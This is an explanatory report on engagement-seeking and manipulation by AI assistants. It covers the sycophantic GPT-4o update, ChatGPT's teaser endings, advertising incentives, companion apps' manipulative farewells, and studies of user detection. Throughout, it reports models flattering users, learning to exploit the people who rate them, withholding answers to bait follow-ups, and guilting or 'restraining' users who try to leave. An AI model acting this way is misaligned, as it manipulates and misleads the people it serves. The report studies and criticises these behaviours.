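The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking scenario the trained model stopped lying and more often steered users away from booking, which was a subtler problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful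 advice as good for the user.

All the users in the experiments were simulated, and some behaved unrealistically by the paper's own account. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also learned harmful behaviour, so the result isn't limited to one small model. But the conversations lasted only one or two turns, and attempts to train over as many as ten were too unstable to reveal much. The study is good evidence that models can learn to exploit the people who rate them, but it doesn't show a model learning to prolong a conversation.

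### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with real users in 2025. Between April 24 and 25, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

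Giving users' ratings more weight in training can push a model toward flattery, even if each reply's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total and users' ratings for 20, the candid reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the split is 60 to 40, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

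OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how different people respond to different versions of a product. In these tests, the company looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Engineers had made many versions of the update and tested a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the best performer HH. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

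A higher return rate isn't enough to tell why people came back. Suppose 60 percent of users return the next day with the old version and 61 percent with the new one. With 100,000 people in each group, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly everyone may find the new version slightly more useful. Or 98 percent of people may behave exactly as before, while the daily return rate of the other 2 percent has jumped from 40 to 90 percent.

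The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the HH update before its release and thought it felt off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did too much to keep the conversation going and validate the user. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers had doubts and that it released the update anyway because the people in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

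The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the *Times* that the tone team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal record of the tests.

Users outside the test complained immediately. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it said the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

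The restored version dated from late March. OpenAI called its replies "more balanced", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The March version was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o in training for answers that users rated highly, and used return visits to help choose which version to release. None of these accounts claims that the company trained the model to maximise return visits. But using them to choose a version is enough to favour flattery if flattery brings people back, as Cheng and colleagues' results suggest.

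OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. Its next default model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating.

### System prompts and product features

A company can also change how its assistant behaves without retraining it. OpenAI's Sunday-night fix shows how quickly a new system prompt can reach everyone who uses a product. A company could just as quickly add an instruction to end every reply with an offer or a question. A prompt may have less effect than training, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with warmth, but changing it takes almost no effort. Businesses that build products on another company's model can also write system prompts.

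Other features affect how easy it is to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that their model can help explain the effects of autoplay and enforced breaks. Autoplay starts the next video before the viewer's considered self has made a choice, and a break gives that self a chance to leave. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has interrupted some long sessions to ask whether it is a good time for a break. The buttons in OpenAI's illustration of this reminder read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

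Memory is harder to classify. An assistant that remembers a user's debts and income can give her better advice in fewer turns. Leaving is also harder for her, because she would have to explain everything again to a competitor. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### Subscriptions and competition for daily use

A subscriber pays the same fee whether she sends ten messages a month or a thousand, but the company pays for the computing power behind every reply. ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, launched in the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month. If each reply cost OpenAI one cent (an invented figure), 100 unnecessary replies would use up an eighth of the fee. A company that earns its money from subscriptions therefore has a reason to keep conversations short.

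A company that sells subscriptions still needs customers to renew. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) presents this as a reason to trust the company, because people who get real help will want to keep paying. This argument has considerable merit, but renewal also depends on habit, since someone who has not opened an app for weeks is likely to wonder why she is paying for it. The most profitable subscriber asks little of the assistant but uses it often enough to keep her subscription.

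Competition adds to the pressure to increase daily use. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

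Some of that pressure comes from users. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 and said it would withdraw GPT-4o, users protested, and within days Altman agreed to keep the old model for paying customers (Fortune, 2026). Some said GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By late November, customers could choose a "friendly" personality for the chatbot. A company that refused to offer one might lose those customers to a competitor that did. But users also objected to HH within hours of its release, so a company competing for users' approval can lose or gain it by flattering them.

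### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives a company a reason to want longer conversations. ChatGPT's advertisers can pay each time an ad appears or is clicked, and Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that OpenAI suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. If a click brings in $3 and one ad in 300 gets a click, each ad earns an average of one cent. An extra reply that carries an ad is then profitable if it costs less than a cent to produce, whereas the same reply to a subscriber who sees no ads only adds to the company's costs.

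A longer conversation can also make ads easier to target. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several turns, and that the system runs auctions to place the ads. But advertisers will usually pay more to reach someone comparing washing machines than someone describing her day. When OpenAI began testing ads, it also kept them away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. The incentive to prolong a conversation should therefore be strongest when people are shopping.

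OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. The company began showing ads to American adults on its Free and Go plans on February 9, 2026. By late August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On October 21, the company announced that ads would reach 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an analyst's estimate that about 60,000 were active in early October, so many seem to have tried it and stopped. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans remain free of ads.

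Before the first ad appeared, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers, that they would always be separate and clearly labelled, and that advertisers would never have access to conversations. The company also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

The promise about answers protects users from recommendations that a sponsor has paid for. Only the promise about time spent rules out a reply that recommends the best washing machine on its merits and then offers to compare five more, with room for an ad beneath each comparison.

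According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the Free plan can turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day. This is some evidence that the company sees free messages as a cost that ads pay for, rather than something it wants to increase for its own sake. That could change as ads become more profitable.

Outsiders can check the labels by looking at them. AdExchanger reports that ads first appeared in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, but the latest format has no box and a less obvious label at the side. OpenAI told the publication that people "shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad". The company has arguably kept that promise by keeping a label, but the ads are now easier to mistake for part of the answer. In September, OpenAI also began testing agents sponsored by businesses, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.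 If users can talk to a sponsor's agent as well as to ChatGPT, they will have to keep track of which one is giving them advice.

### Return visits as a sign of value

OpenAI's fullest statement on engagement is its August 2025 post on what it optimises for. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

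Return visits are worth counting because a user who comes back the next day has had time to try the advice and to consider asking someone else. A user who clicks a thumbs-up has usually done neither. A company that ignored returns might also not notice that its assistant was driving people away. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's considered self decides whether to open the app, so she returns only if she expects her visits to do her some good on balance.

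A user's return is a poor guide to how much she benefits. If the content at the table's starting point made users want more, so that a visit doubled from four items to eight, her benefit would fall from 8 to 4 and she would still come back. The model also assumes that people can roughly predict how much they will benefit and never open the app by reflex, which doesn't fit the man who picks up his phone in bed to ask one question and most nights wishes he had stopped there.

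How often people return also depends on how often they need help. The woman with the car loan may have no reason to ask about debt again until she next borrows money. Even if the assistant settled her question completely, her absence the next morning would count as a failure when success is measured by daily users.

Return visits are probably a fair sign of value for a tool such as a coding assistant, whose users soon find out whether the code works. They are a weaker sign when people come for reassurance, because flattery can also bring them back. A team that has to increase daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year, rather than just track the number, will be tempted by any change that raises it, whether or not the change helps the people who return.

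### What outsiders can verify

A company can promise not to optimise for time spent and still set a target for daily users. OpenAI could have kept its promise while choosing the version of ChatGPT that people opened most often. The memo of October 2025 therefore shows how much the company's promises leave out, but not that it broke one.

An outsider also can't tell from a conversation which reward signals shaped the model or which test results led the company to release it. Most of what the public knows about the GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI's accounts and from employees who spoke to reporters, some anonymously. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that ads had had no effect on "consumer trust metrics", but it didn't specify the metrics or give any figures in the announcement.

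Courts may eventually force companies to disclose more about how they tune assistants. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage users to trust it, and that it misled the public about safety. No court has ruled on these claims. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, which suggests that the states are extending their scrutiny of social media to chatbots.

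Regular audits would not depend on a lawsuit or a leak. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes that regulators require independent audits of AI advertising systems and make companies separate the staff who optimise ads from those who shape the model's behaviour. This separation would stop advertising staff from adjusting the assistant to suit their own targets. It would not have prevented the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released nine months before it had any ads. An auditor would also need to see which rewards the company used in training and which figures it used to choose between versions.

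## What engagement-seeking looks like in a conversation

Users can't inspect a company's training rewards or test results, but they can read its assistant's replies. Four habits can prolong a conversation without helping the user: padding replies and asking needless questions, ending with a hint of something more to come, expressing unprompted intimacy, and resisting when the user tries to leave. Each resembles something a good adviser does. A doctor also asks questions, offers further help, shows sympathy and sometimes stops a patient at the door to add a warning.

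A dark pattern is a design tactic that steers users against their own interest, such as letting them accept cookies with one click but requiring several to decline. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, lists 37 that could apply to chatbots. Joshi and colleagues started with patterns that researchers had already described in games, online shops and social media, worked out how each might appear in a chatbot, and looked for examples in current products. The examples show what chatbots can do, but not how often they do it. Joshi and colleagues count a tactic as a dark pattern even if nobody intended it, because a language model can acquire manipulative habits without a designer choosing them.

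### Padding and needless questions

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. A padded reply explains why eggs are nutritious and how to choose a pan before giving the time. A good reply might be just as long if it gave separate times for soft and hard yolks.

Padding alone is weak evidence of engagement-seeking. It lengthens reading time but gives the user no reason to write again, and the company pays to generate every extra word. OpenAI seems to regard padding as a defect. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced a May 28 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, a ChatGPT model, that would reduce the number of overly long replies.

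Questions prolong a conversation more directly. A question is worth asking if the user's answer could change the advice. If the woman with the car loan hasn't mentioned her interest rate, the assistant needs to ask for it. But if it asks how she feels about debt in general after telling her what to do, her answer probably won't change the advice.

Many cases are less clear. When Joshi and colleagues asked about types of furniture for a feng shui design, both ChatGPT and Claude asked for the home's layout, room dimensions, budget and details of the current furniture. The researchers present this as an example of getting people to reveal more than they intended, but accept that such questions can help. An assistant would need the dimensions to arrange a particular room, but not to explain which kinds of furniture suit the style.

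Joshi and colleagues are arguably too hard on ChatGPT in another test. After answering a question about making sense of lab results, ChatGPT offered to help interpret the user's own report and suggested leaving out her name and ID number. They class this as requesting extra data when a user is under pressure. But ChatGPT had already answered the question and was clear about what it would provide, and someone who asks how to read lab results probably has some to read.

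### Useful offers and teasers

An assistant makes a useful offer when it has answered the question completely and says what it would provide next, but it is using a teaser if it hints at something without saying what it contains or holds back part of what the user asked for. The table gives invented examples of both, written as closing lines that the woman with the car loan might see after asking whether to repay it early.

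| Closing line | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I can turn this into a month-by-month repayment plan." | Useful offer | She has her answer and knows what she would get |
| "Most borrowers make one costly mistake here. Want to know what it is?" | Teaser | She can't tell what she would get |
| "Shall I check whether repayment fees would cancel out the saving?" | Teaser | It names its content, but the fees are part of her question |
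| "Ask the lender about repayment fees before you pay." | Neither | It gives her the information immediately |

Useful offers and teasers can both begin with "If you want", so the opening words don't reliably distinguish them. An offer that says what the user would get can still produce something worthless, such as a budget she never opens again. But she can decide whether she wants a budget before replying, while a teaser makes her send another message to find out what the offer is.

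Hiding what an offer contains makes people accept offers they would otherwise decline. Suppose an assistant makes five offers, and each takes the user 1 unit of time to accept. One is worth 5 units to her and the others are worth nothing. If the assistant says what each offer provides, she accepts the valuable one and gains 5 − 1 = 4. If it uses teasers that hide the content and she accepts all five, she gains 5 − 5 = 0, the same as if she had declined them all. But the teasers would look five times as successful in a company's logs, because she accepted five offers instead of one.

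### The teasers of March 2026

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company promised more fluid conversations with fewer "unnecessary dead ends". By March 7, users were complaining on Reddit that ChatGPT was holding back information to make them ask for it.

*ChatGPT Now Withholds Answers to Bait Users Into Follow-Up Prompts* (AI Productivity, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a list of cars that met certain requirements. ChatGPT supplied a list, then mentioned three "even better" cars, one of them "truly underrated", and offered to name them if the user was interested. This offer fails both parts of the test for a useful offer, because it doesn't name the cars and because the best matches belonged in the list the user requested.

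Other endings resembled the advertisements at the bottom of low-quality websites. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Is Now Using Clickbait Phrases Like "One Strange Trick" in Responses* reports one that offered to reveal, in capital letters, the one thing doctors almost never think to check. Some users said the endings had made them stop using ChatGPT, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT's Teaser-Style Follow-Ups*. These forum complaints show what kind of replies people saw, but not how common the replies were or how many people stopped using ChatGPT.

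In a one-sentence announcement on March 16, OpenAI described an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses". Its examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". OpenAI didn't explain what caused the phrasing, how often it appeared or whether it made people send more messages.

The announcement also didn't mention any other model, although people had complained about several. According to Particle.news, Android Headlines reported that OpenAI was making similar adjustments to GPT-5.4 Thinking, released two days after GPT-5.3 Instant. The complaints about later models are anecdotal, and users already annoyed by teasers may notice them more or mistake ordinary offers for teasers.

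### A test without a system prompt

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by a researcher who was about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether models produced such endings on their own. The researcher gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google random questions from Alpaca Eval, a standard set of test prompts, without a system prompt. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then sorted the replies into three groups: those that simply answered or asked for clarification, those that offered related work, and those that ended with engagement bait.

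The researcher found no bait in the 864 replies. GPT-5-mini had flagged three, but the researcher read them and decided they were not bait. The post describes no similar check of the other replies, so any bait that GPT-5-mini missed would not appear in the count.

General test questions might rarely invite a teaser, so the researcher also asked "How can I rake my yard?", which had often produced one on the ChatGPT website. It produced none in 450 runs across GPT-5 models without a system prompt. If 1 percent of such replies contained a teaser, the chance of seeing none in 450 independent runs would be about 1 percent.

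Ordinary offers to do related work were much more common, but the rate varied widely between models.

| Model, without a system prompt | Replies | Offered related work | Only answered or asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% | 87.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% | 52.4% |
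| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 126 | 19.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% | 27.4% |

The difference between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini is far too large to be due to chance. The Claude models can't be ranked, because Opus made six offers in only 33 replies, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 34 percent.

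These offers alone are not evidence of engagement-seeking. GPT-5.4 mini might have offered something worthwhile in most of the 142 replies where it made an offer, and the table doesn't show whether anyone would have accepted. But a user who gets an offer in seven replies out of ten will either learn to skip them or have to keep deciding whether to accept.

A test of single replies also can't detect behaviour that develops over a conversation. An assistant might answer the question about raking without bait and still become possessive when the user says goodbye, so researchers need to test longer conversations too.

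### Why the system prompt is the main suspect

The researcher infers that a change to ChatGPT's system prompt caused the teasers. One reason is that the bait did not appear without a system prompt. Another is that complaints seemed to begin at about the same time for several models on the ChatGPT website, and the behaviour then stopped in all of them. The question about raking still produced a teaser on March 16 but not on March 17.

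A shared instruction would explain such sudden changes better than training each model separately. OpenAI had also recently changed ChatGPT's manner through a system prompt. On January 22, it announced a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant in a release note titled "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update".

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to give the same models ChatGPT's system prompt from early March and see whether the teasers return. Without it, the cause could be something else on the website, such as its use of earlier conversations or a different version of the model. The researcher calls the evidence on timing "pretty speculative", because it comes from when people happened to post complaints and which models they named.

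Even if the system prompt triggered the teasers, the post allows that training with reward signals could have left a tendency that the new prompt brought out by accident. The table makes this plausible, since some models had a strong habit of adding offers without a system prompt. An instruction to sound livelier might turn that habit into teasers.

If the teasers came from a system prompt, OpenAI would still be responsible for them, because it writes the prompt. It could remove them quickly, but we still wouldn't know whether it had wanted them. Someone might have asked for more follow-ups to increase use, or for a warmer style without expecting clickbait.

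### Unprompted intimacy

An assistant can also prolong use by presenting itself as a friend. For example, a man asks for a lasagne recipe and the assistant replies that it has missed him. He didn't ask for closeness, and the remark doesn't help him cook. But if he asks how to settle his late mother's estate, it is ordinary courtesy to say "I'm sorry about your mother" before explaining the paperwork.

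When Joshi and colleagues told Meta's assistant that they wanted to share a secret, it answered "your secret's safe with me". Asked to promise, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". The assistant could not guarantee this, because people who work for an AI company may read users' conversations to check safety or improve the product. A better reply would have been friendly and explained who might see the secret.

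Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell an ongoing relationship with a chatbot, so their users may want displays of affection. Joshi and colleagues describe companions that discuss films they claim to have watched. This is harmless if the user has knowingly chosen a role-play. They object to making it the default, because users can become attached without choosing that kind of relationship, and a company can then use the attachment to sell them things. Replika, for instance, sent one user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user tried to open them, the chatbot suggested that the two of them might someday upgrade to the paid version together.

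Engagement-seeking is harder to justify in general-purpose assistants. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. Users can hold ChatGPT to this standard, but the section doesn't show that the model follows it.

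### Companion apps and the goodbye

The best evidence on these behaviours concerns what chatbots do when people try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 percent of the conversations in each set contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "talk to you later". Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and appeared in over 50 percent of some of the longest. A company that wanted to keep its most engaged users from leaving could therefore often tell when they were about to go.

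The researchers then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion before the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each was manipulative. None of the 1,200 farewells came from an actual user trying to leave, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

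PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59 percent of the time, Talkie 57 percent, Replika 31 percent, Character.AI 26.5 percent and Chai 13.5 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. The widely quoted figure of 37 percent is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31 percent.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically stopping the user from going. A few continued as though the user hadn't said goodbye.

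An innocent reply to a farewell can be as short as "Take care", or it can delay the user for a good reason. If someone who has been asking about cold medicines says she is going to bed, an assistant might add that two of the products she mentioned both contain paracetamol. The assistant tells her this immediately, so she doesn't have to continue the conversation to find out.

The audit showed that this behaviour was common in several popular apps after only four exchanges. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it came from training, the developers' instructions or some unplanned effect. The audit also excluded general assistants such as ChatGPT, so its rates don't apply to them.

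### What the hooks do to users

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which an imaginary companion gave either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments with the audit. The percentages in the second column, together with the omitted category, add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic.

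| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes physically stopping the user | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
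| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies made people stay longer and write more. The hint was by far the most effective. After the chatbot said it had "one more thing" to say, people sent an average of 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The abstract reports the largest effect as a 14-fold increase, but that ratio is so large partly because almost nobody wrote again after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 80 seconds.

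Many of the additional messages, which would appear as engagement in a company's logs, were attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written at least once more after a manipulative reply, and in 75 percent of them the person repeated that they were going. About 43 percent responded politely, including one person who told the needy chatbot "You take care of yourself too". When the chatbot claimed to grab people by the arm, a third of those who wrote back reacted negatively, and one asked whether it was threatening them.

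De Freitas and colleagues attribute the longer stays to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In their statistical analysis, curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages and more words after each of the manipulative replies, but not why they spent more time, which is consistent with people complaining in short bursts. However, participants rated these feelings after the chat, so its last minutes could have influenced their ratings.

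In another experiment, which gives clearer evidence on enjoyment, researchers randomly assigned 1,160 people to chat for 5 or 15 minutes, then gave them either a neutral goodbye or the hint. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, but how much people expected to enjoy continuing stayed at about 57. The hint worked equally well after short and long conversations, so its effect didn't depend on much of a relationship.

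The risk to a company depends on how obvious the manipulation is. Intention to stop using the app rose from 46 to 74 points when the chatbot described restraining the user, and to 70 when it implied that leaving would hurt it. People also said they were more likely to warn others about the app. The hint had no detectable effect on either measure, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

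So the reply that held people longest also gave them little reason to leave the app. Yet the hint about "one more thing" has the same structure as ChatGPT's teasers, which annoyed some people so much that they said they had quit. Perhaps people forgive a hook once, especially from a companion, but resent it at the end of every answer from a tool. The experiment showed each person only one reply, so it couldn't measure how irritation builds up.

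The chatting experiments were artificial in other ways too. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so nobody was leaving for a reason of their own, such as catching a bus. Participants also had to wait for Jessie's reply before they could end the conversation. In everyday use, someone in a hurry might ignore the hint, and a lonely person who had confided in the same companion for months might find it much harder to leave.

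### Features outside the replies

An app's features can keep people in a conversation even when there is nothing wrong with the replies. Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days, according to Joshi and colleagues, and they can spend the rewards on clothes for the companion or furniture for its room. A streak like this might help someone who has chosen to practise Spanish every day, but a companion app user with nothing to talk about may log in only to protect the reward.

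ChatGPT's reminder to take a break also makes one choice easier than the other. "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while "This was helpful" is plain text that doesn't make clear that it ends the session. Joshi and colleagues consider this a dark pattern. Their criticism is fair, but a reminder with a badly designed exit still interrupts the user, and may help her more than no reminder.

Some of the tactics Joshi and colleagues list are warnings about what companies could do. The researchers had no evidence, for example, that any company was using signs of emotional vulnerability to time advertisements. They also hadn't seen a chatbot demand payment to preserve a user's memories or custom companion, though they point out that such a demand would put a lot of pressure on someone attached to the companion.

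They recommend that companies change both the replies and the features around them by providing natural stopping points and simple exits, showing people summaries of their use, and making simulated emotion opt-in. An exit button as prominent as "Keep chatting" would be easy to build, and anyone could check for it in a screenshot.

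## What users notice and what they miss

A screenshot can show a badly designed exit button, but a single reply rarely shows whether a company has tuned its assistant to prolong conversations. Assistants tuned this way often just answer the question, and other assistants sometimes end with an offer to do more. Users therefore have to infer the motive from signs that both kinds of assistant produce, though at different rates.

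### What a closing line reveals

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her assistant is seeking engagement. Such an assistant ends 60 percent of its answers with a hook, meaning a closing line that invites another message, while an honest one does so in 20 percent. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Each hook then changes her odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (hook rate if engagement-seeking / hook rate if honest)

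She starts at odds of 1 to 9, and each hook multiplies them by 3. Three independent hooks in a row bring them to 27 to 9, a probability of 75 percent. If honest assistants used hooks in 50 percent of their answers, each hook would multiply her odds by only 1.2, and three would raise her estimate from 10 percent to 16 percent.

Few users know how often an honest assistant uses hooks. Even ordinary offers of related work varied widely across eight models that a researcher ran without a system prompt, appearing in 6 to 71 percent of replies. Someone used to one assistant could find another suspicious just because it behaves differently.

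Hooks that come from one fixed style are also not independent evidence. If the system prompt instructs the assistant to end every answer with a hook, as may have happened with ChatGPT's teasers, hooks after the first give the user no new evidence. Suppose 60 percent of engagement-seeking assistants have such a style and 20 percent of honest ones do. If a user initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her assistant is engagement-seeking, the first hook raises her estimate to 25 percent, and later hooks don't change it.

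Users may also forget the answers that ended without a hook. Suppose again that hooks are independent and appear at the original rates, in 60 percent of answers from an engagement-seeking assistant and 20 percent from an honest one. If three of the last ten answers had a hook and the user counts only those three, she will put the chance that the assistant is engagement-seeking at 75 percent. But an engagement-seeking assistant is half as likely as an honest one to end an answer without a hook (40 percent against 80), so the seven plain endings outweigh the three hooks. Counting all ten answers should lower her estimate to about 2 percent.

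Behavior that honest assistants almost never show is much stronger evidence of engagement-seeking than an ordinary hook is. If engagement-seeking assistants hold back part of the requested answer 10 percent of the time and honest ones 1 percent, seeing it once raises a user's estimate that the assistant is engagement-seeking from 10 to 53 percent, slightly more than two ordinary hooks would.

### Which tactics people recognise

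Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, tested whether people can spot manipulative replies. They showed 34 people 11 short chatbot conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and interviewed them for 60 to 90 minutes. The manipulative tactics came from earlier research and 482 reported chatbot incidents. Participants recognised an average of about 7.5 of the 11 manipulative replies, with individual scores ranging from two to 11.

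Recognition depended heavily on the tactic, as these six examples show.

| Tactic | What the chatbot did | Participants who recognised it, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Turned a role-play sexual with a 14-year-old | 31 |
| Brand favouritism | Added Amazon products to advice about sleep | 31 |
| Simulated authority | Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Padding | Explained a simple coding bug at great length | 19 |
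| Flattery | Gave a flattering estimate of the user's IQ | 17 |
| Undisclosed sources | Summarised an article from behind a paywall | 15 |

Padding and flattery are the two in this table that most resemble everyday engagement-seeking, and about half the participants missed each of them.

People were quickest to object when a reply broke a rule they already held. They knew that a chatbot can't have a counselling licence, that an answer about an election shouldn't favour one side, and that advice about sleep doesn't need product links. Inferences about their private lives and sudden personal questions unsettled them. They noticed padding when it slowed them down, and flattery when the praise came without reasons.

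Experience with a particular trick also helped users notice it. One participant was suspicious of a list of academic references because ChatGPT had often given her links that didn't match their descriptions. Another recalled asking for product advice and getting random Amazon links.

Many of these obvious signs are also strong evidence, since an honest assistant should almost never invent a licence number. Flattery and padding are harder to notice, and they are weaker evidence of motive even when users notice them.

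Participants who missed a tactic often mistook it for normal help. They expected chatbots to be polite and thorough, so compliments seemed courteous and long answers seemed careful. In one scenario, the assistant praised a user for stopping her medication. One participant found this heart-warming but felt deceived after she read the more responsible reply.

Others paid little attention to anything but the task. If the long explanation contained the solution to the coding bug, they said everything was fine. A few trusted the chatbot more than themselves. One woman, who rated her knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would assume the chatbot was right to put her in the top 1 or 2 percent for intelligence.

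Despite her example, Shi and colleagues found no clear relationship between self-rated AI literacy and recognition. With 34 participants, they could have reliably detected only a strong relationship, and people may misjudge how much they know. But the result is plausible, because knowing how a language model predicts the next word doesn't help anyone judge whether a compliment is deserved.

People probably notice less in everyday use than they did in the study. The study's advertisement didn't mention manipulation, but the interviewers asked about it, and participants could compare the two replies side by side. Someone at home sees one reply and has no reason to look for a tactic. The participants were aged 18 to 29 and had all used a chatbot at least five times in the previous month, so older or less experienced people may do better or worse.

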